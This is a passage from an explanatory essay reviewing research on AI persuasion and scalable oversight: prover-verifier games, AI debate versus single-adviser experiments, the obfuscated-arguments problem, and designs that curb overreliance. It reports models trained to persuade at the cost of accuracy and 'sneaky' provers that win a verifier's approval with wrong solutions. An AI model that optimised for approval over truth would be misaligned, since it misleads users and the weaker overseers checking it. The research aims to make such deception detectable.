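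But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points but persuasion didn't increase. Similarly, in the study of conspiracy theories, Gemini's share of false claims was twice Claude's, but Gemini raised belief less. A model that tries to produce many facts may run out of good evidence and start using bad evidence.

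In a cleaner example of selection, Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. With open-weight models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The loss of accuracy was small, but selecting for persuasion was enough to cause it, even though nobody had asked for inaccurate replies.

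### Rewarding reasoning that a weaker reader can check

Training can reward reasoning that a weaker reader can check, instead of whatever convinces today's raters, and can also make that reader harder to fool. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using school maths problems with known answers.

The method uses a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which scores them. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. The researchers wanted the pair to have two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover that is trying to fool it. Training proceeds in rounds:

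1. The researchers train the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions, so that it learns to give right ones higher scores.
2. They tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. They add the prover's new solutions to the mixture and train a fresh verifier, which learns to catch tricks that worked on the last one.
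4. They train the prover against the new verifier and repeat the process.

The reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's other solutions to the same problem in the same role. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ when the solution suits the role and −V′ when it doesn't. A solution with a below-average score gets −1. The helpful prover therefore gets a negative reward for a convincing wrong solution, while ordinary approval training would reward it.

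The third step is the main difference from the example with 100 questions, where raters kept missing hidden errors 80% of the time however common the errors became. Here, the verifier learns from the errors that fooled earlier verifiers, so errors become harder to hide. In later rounds, the sneaky prover did need more training to find convincing wrong solutions.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether its solutions were right or wrong. They trained it until less than 20% of its solutions were correct, which shows that a model can learn to win a judge's approval with mostly wrong solutions when the judge has weaknesses to exploit. Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally made it harder to exploit.

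### Did people find the solutions easier to judge?

The researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected almost 16,000 judgements. Training the prover only to get the right answer made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. When training included the verifier, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from one round to the next. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and the prover solved many more problems.

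The evidence that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this problem but state the finding without qualification in their abstract.

Training the prover to write checkable solutions made it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' prover at about 60%, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax" and suggest that developers might avoid it by letting one model solve the problem freely and training a second to turn its work into a solution that people can check.

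Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. Their solver got 57.0% of problems right, and 56.9% were still right after a translator rewrote its solutions. Their own version of the earlier method reached only 22.3%, though they note that it wrote its proof without reasoning first, which may have made it look worse than it should. The rewritten solutions were shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could judge them better.

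A translator must also rewrite the solver's wrong answers, and making the argument for a wrong answer clearer helps only if it makes the errors easier to see.

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) also found that training only for correct answers made reasoning less legible, while training with several other "listener" models kept it easy to follow. But the legibility ratings came from a language model. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently, and that reasoning may look coherent at each step but skip something only a strong model can fill in.

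None of this research has shown that non-experts can check such solutions. Kirchner and colleagues' contractors judged school maths, which most of them could probably have solved with more time. The small verifier also had an advantage over people using a chatbot, because it had trained on many solutions marked right or wrong. A verifier trained on electrical questions could learn that "coiling makes no difference" usually appears in wrong answers, but someone reading about extension reels for the first time wouldn't know that.

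## Does seeing the case against an answer help?

A reader who can't tell whether an argument is sound may still be able to tell which of two arguments is better. If one chatbot says that coiling a cable makes no difference and another replies that the loops trap one another's heat, the reader at least learns which step to question. Someone with a single chatbot answer can't watch two experts answer each other's objections, as Goldman's novice could.

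In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed setting up such contests deliberately, so that people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In most experiments, a debate works roughly like this:

1. The judge sees a question and two possible answers, one right and one wrong, but lacks the text or the knowledge needed to choose.
2. Two equally capable advocates, who have what the judge lacks, each defend one of the answers. They don't choose which.
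3. Both write an opening argument without seeing the other's.
4. In later rounds, they attack each other's arguments and defend their own. In some versions, the judge can ask questions.
5. The judge picks an answer and says how confident they are.

The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, the honest advocate has an advantage even when the judge could not have found the flaw alone.

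Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one of the two answers. The adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. Judges can't raise their accuracy in either format just by becoming more trusting or more suspicious overall, so accuracy measures fairly directly how well they tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Experiments with human advocates

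The earliest of these experiments found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The writers could support their case with short quotations, and earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story, too little to read it. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate when they also had the quotations. Adding the arguments to the quotations did not help.

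The two arguments in that study did not respond to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments. It gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. Judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly with only the story and quotations, and 72.2% after reading the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

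One published example suggests why a rebuttal may not settle which answer is right. In the story, a ship is carrying people to its masters, and the wrong answer says that bounty hunters are waiting for them. The opposing side objects that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The objection is strong, but no quotation can prove it, so a judge who hasn't read the whole story has to take it on trust.

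*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result with similar stories. Judges couldn't open the story, but the software showed them which quotations were genuine. They could ask questions and decide when to stop. With human advocates, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = .04), even though debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

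The researchers ranked judges with a score that rewarded honest confidence:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

A judge loses 0.15 points for giving the right answer a probability of 90% and 3.3 points for giving it 10%. Someone who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. The penalty for extra rounds explains part of the low score, but judges were also too often confident in the wrong answer.

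Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the advocate and found no advantage for debate. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 used few new quotations and rarely responded to its opponent's arguments. When it argued alone for the wrong answer, judges were still right 87% of the time, compared with 60% when a human adviser did the same. Newer models are much more persuasive, so GPT-4's consultancy result is a poor guide to how well a single AI adviser could mislead judges now.

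Of the 19 people who took turns as judges and debaters, 12 belonged to a university debating team and six to the research team, so these judges were not typical lay readers.

### Stronger AI advocates

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo as the advocates. For each turn, the model wrote 16 arguments, and another model chose the most persuasive. The software again verified quotations. After weeks of practice, human judges were right 88% of the time with debates and 78% with a single adviser. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

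Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who read a finished transcript. This is encouraging for ordinary readers, who might not know what to ask. But the researchers kept only 21 of their 30 recruits, selecting them for agreement with one another and the quality of their written reasons, so most people would probably do somewhat worse.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advocates were, using AI models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers, who argued unopposed, made them less accurate. Selecting for persuasion helped honest debaters more than dishonest ones, while among single advisers it mostly helped those defending wrong answers. If people respond in the same way, adding an opponent could reduce the danger of training a model to win approval.

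### Contested claims and unfamiliar science

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges who already had opinions to defend, unlike people judging a question about an obscure story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. GPT-4o argued one side or both, with access to reference sources.

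In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued over pairs of statements about subjects such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules, in three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant read one debate or questioned one adviser, and was not allowed to look anything up. The study used neither a hidden text nor verified quotations.

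The table shows judges' accuracy in these experiments. Where judges answered both before and after the advice or debate, the first column gives the starting accuracy of the adviser and debate groups.

| Experiment | Without or before the arguments | Single adviser | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 74.8% | – | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | – | 74% | 84% |
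| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% / 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% / 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

The debate group in the last row began well below the adviser group, and below chance, so it had more mistakes to correct. Carro and colleagues had two more groups read debates before discussing them with other people or with AI models. Accuracy rose by 11 points in one group and 4 in the other, but neither rise was statistically significant. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is probably a better estimate than the 16-point gain in the first group alone.

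We can avoid the problem of unequal starting points by counting how many people changed their minds in each direction, using the published figures.

| Experiment and format | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 46% | 31% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 41% | 44% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate (all three groups) | 35% | 16% |

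Debate did not correct more mistakes than a single adviser in either experiment, but far fewer people gave up a right answer after a debate. A single adviser, right or wrong, can win people over easily because no one argues back. An opponent makes persuasion harder in both cases, and seems to hinder the advocate for the wrong answer more.

Debate helped sceptics about COVID-19 less clearly than it helped people with mainstream views. Sceptics ended 4.7 points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .2), while people with mainstream views ended 15.2 points more accurate. But sceptics' accuracy rose by 7 points after debates, as much as the other group's. The gap between debate and a single adviser was smaller for sceptics mainly because they also improved with a single adviser.

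People became more confident in both formats, whether or not they became more accurate. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who questioned a single adviser became slightly less accurate, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Confidence rose less after debates, from 58 to 68 in the first group.

Discussing the debate with other people made almost no difference. In the human discussion groups, 63.0% had the right answer after reading the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. Discussion had spread the right answer to the Linda puzzle because anyone who had solved it could prove it to the others, but nobody in these groups could prove what had happened at a fusion laboratory.

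### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers compared debate with different things. Parrish and colleagues gave everyone quotations, so they measured what arguments add to them. Khan and colleagues compared debate with unaided guessing, so their 28-point gain includes the value of the quotations. When they tested AI judges, those given only quotations did better than those given both quotations and arguments, because free-form argument helped the dishonest side. Parrish and colleagues also found that the quotations helped and the arguments did not.

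Verified evidence therefore probably accounts for much of the success with hidden stories, as Khan and colleagues also say. Without verification, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge couldn't find out. Two-sided explanations usually lack this protection. In the fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, for example, ChatGPT could invent a fact for either side.

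Verified quotations can't be essential, because participants in Carro and colleagues' study improved without them. The topics may explain this, since an advocate can help a great deal by reminding judges of something they already know. In a published example, one side claims that the United States restricted supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other claims that no such aircraft was ever viable. The honest debater mentions Concorde. Many people who had forgotten about Concorde would recognise the name, and its existence refutes the other side's claim.

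The number of turns seems to matter less. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit after one turn or two. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that AI judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. On harder questions, these judges were right 56.7% of the time with a single adviser, 62.0% with two advisers who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other, and 65.7% with a debate. If this holds for people, more than half of the benefit comes from seeing both cases, and the rest from the rebuttals.

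A larger uncertainty is whether debate helps when the judge lacks skill and not just information. Judges can understand a quotation from a story they haven't read, but if they have never studied electromagnetism, they may not understand the decisive step in a physics solution even when an advocate points to it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a gap in information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Judges also did better with debate than without help when they lacked a text that the debaters had, but the results were mixed on other tasks, including mathematics and coding.

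Palod and colleagues came closest to testing whether seeing both sides helps people judge answers from an AI more skilled than they are. Reading the case for and against an answer to an exam problem helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones no more than reading a full reasoning trace did. However, one model wrote both sides as a single text, so the study didn't test debate.

### Flaws that nobody can find

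Debate relies on the honest advocate to find the flaw in the other side's argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes described one way this can fail, called the obfuscated arguments problem. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras define it as a case where a debater breaks a question into many smaller ones and answers each, and only one answer is wrong, but neither debater can work out which.

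Suppose a debater wants to convince the judge that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent can run a quick standard test that shows the number isn't prime, so it knows that one of the claims is false. But finding the false claim means finding a factor, and nobody has published a fast way to do that for such numbers on an ordinary computer.

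In this case, the opponent could show the judge the result of the test. Most questions have no such test, and the opponent can only say that something in the argument must be wrong. A dishonest opponent could make the same complaint about a sound argument, so a judge who always accepts the complaint will reject sound arguments too. If the judge ignores it, a careful liar will win.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose changing the rules so that the opponent estimates how likely each smaller answer is to be right, instead of having to name the false one. Their case is mathematical and depends on assumptions about what the debaters can compute. The experiments with stories provide little evidence about the problem, because an honest debater who had read the story could usually find the relevant passage. Even so, Michael and colleagues found that the honest side had failed to use important evidence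 in 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong.

The false claim about the coiled cable is different, because an advocate who knew about heat could find it immediately. The reader would then find it hard to decide which advocate to believe. Evidence from outside the argument, such as the limit printed on the drum, can settle that, but only if someone knows which claim to check.

### Questions, answering first and warnings

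Most people will never watch two AI systems debate, so researchers have also tried simpler measures. Zhou and colleagues found that clearer layouts can help people check worked solutions. Other measures aim to make readers think harder about the same text.

In 2023, Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested whether an AI could help people spot flawed arguments by asking questions. They asked 204 people whether arguments about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some participants saw an AI's explanation of what was wrong, while others saw the same information as a question and had to draw the conclusion themselves. People recognised more of the flawed arguments with the questions than with the explanations or with no help. But the AI was always right, so the experiment can't show whether questions help people reject a wrong answer. The questions may also have made people more suspicious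 of every argument, so this gain alone doesn't show that they got better at telling flawed arguments from valid ones.

Another approach is to have people answer before they see the AI's advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this alongside two other designs, which made people wait for the advice or ask for it. With 199 participants, the three designs together reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. Lower overreliance doesn't show that people got better at telling good advice from bad, and the combined result doesn't show whether answering first helps on its own.

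Answering first doesn't guarantee good judgement. In Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, all 400 participants answered first, then saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again. One group got ordinary advice. A second also got a disclaimer telling them to verify the information. A third saw red and pink highlighting on words the model was less certain about. A fourth got an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out.

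The table shows how often people whose first answer differed from the advice switched to it on two difficult LSAT questions. We calculated d′ and c.

| Advice | Switched, advice right | Switched, advice wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

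Highlighting mostly made people follow advice less often, by 18 percentage points when it was wrong and 14 when it was right. Leaving the answer implicit also made people follow both right and wrong advice less often. It may have helped them tell the two apart slightly better, but they took longer.

Only the disclaimer seems to have helped people tell right advice from wrong without making them reject more of the right advice. This is surprising because the same disclaimer appeared under both right and wrong advice, so it gave no clue about which was which. It may have prompted people to reread the question, which contains everything needed to check an LSAT answer. That would fit the evidence that people find more errors when someone asks them to look.

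The result is fragile, though. Bo and colleagues report a significant improvement in their own measure of appropriate reliance (p = .04), but this was one of several comparisons they made. Each group made only about 170 relevant judgements on two questions, so the difference in d′ could be due to chance. The disclaimer did not produce a similar improvement when people estimated from photographs how many beans were in a jar, a task where rereading the question would not help. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a notice they see every time.

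People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right here too. On the LSAT questions, it rose more after they wrongly followed or ignored the advice than after they made the right choice.

### With one answer on the screen

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser. The experiments make that position look worse than it usually is, because they assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. In the COVID-19 study, people ended up right 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they responded the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time, compared with 70% after a debate. They would do better with the single adviser than with a debate once the adviser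 was right more than about 70% of the time.

Asking for the opposing case is most worthwhile when the chatbot is unreliable on the subject, or when acting on a wrong answer would do serious harm. The debate experiments did not test asking the same chatbot to argue against its own answer. The two-sided explanations that Si and colleagues tested are closer to this, and the results suggest that readers will become more cautious about right answers as well as wrong ones. Being more cautious about right answers is a reasonable tradeoff when a wrong one could start a fire in the garage.

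The evidence supports checking quotations more than weighing arguments. A reader can ask which passage in a source would settle the question, then open the source and see whether it's there. Readers who have some idea of the answer can also write it down first, so they can at least tell when the chatbot has changed their mind. Feeling surer after reading the explanation shouldn't count for much, since people felt surer even when a single adviser had made them no more accurate.

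If the person in the garage asks for the strongest case against using the reel, the chatbot may well reply that coiled cable overheats and that a reel's load limit is lower when the cable is coiled. The person still can't judge the physics, but now knows to look for a second number on the drum.
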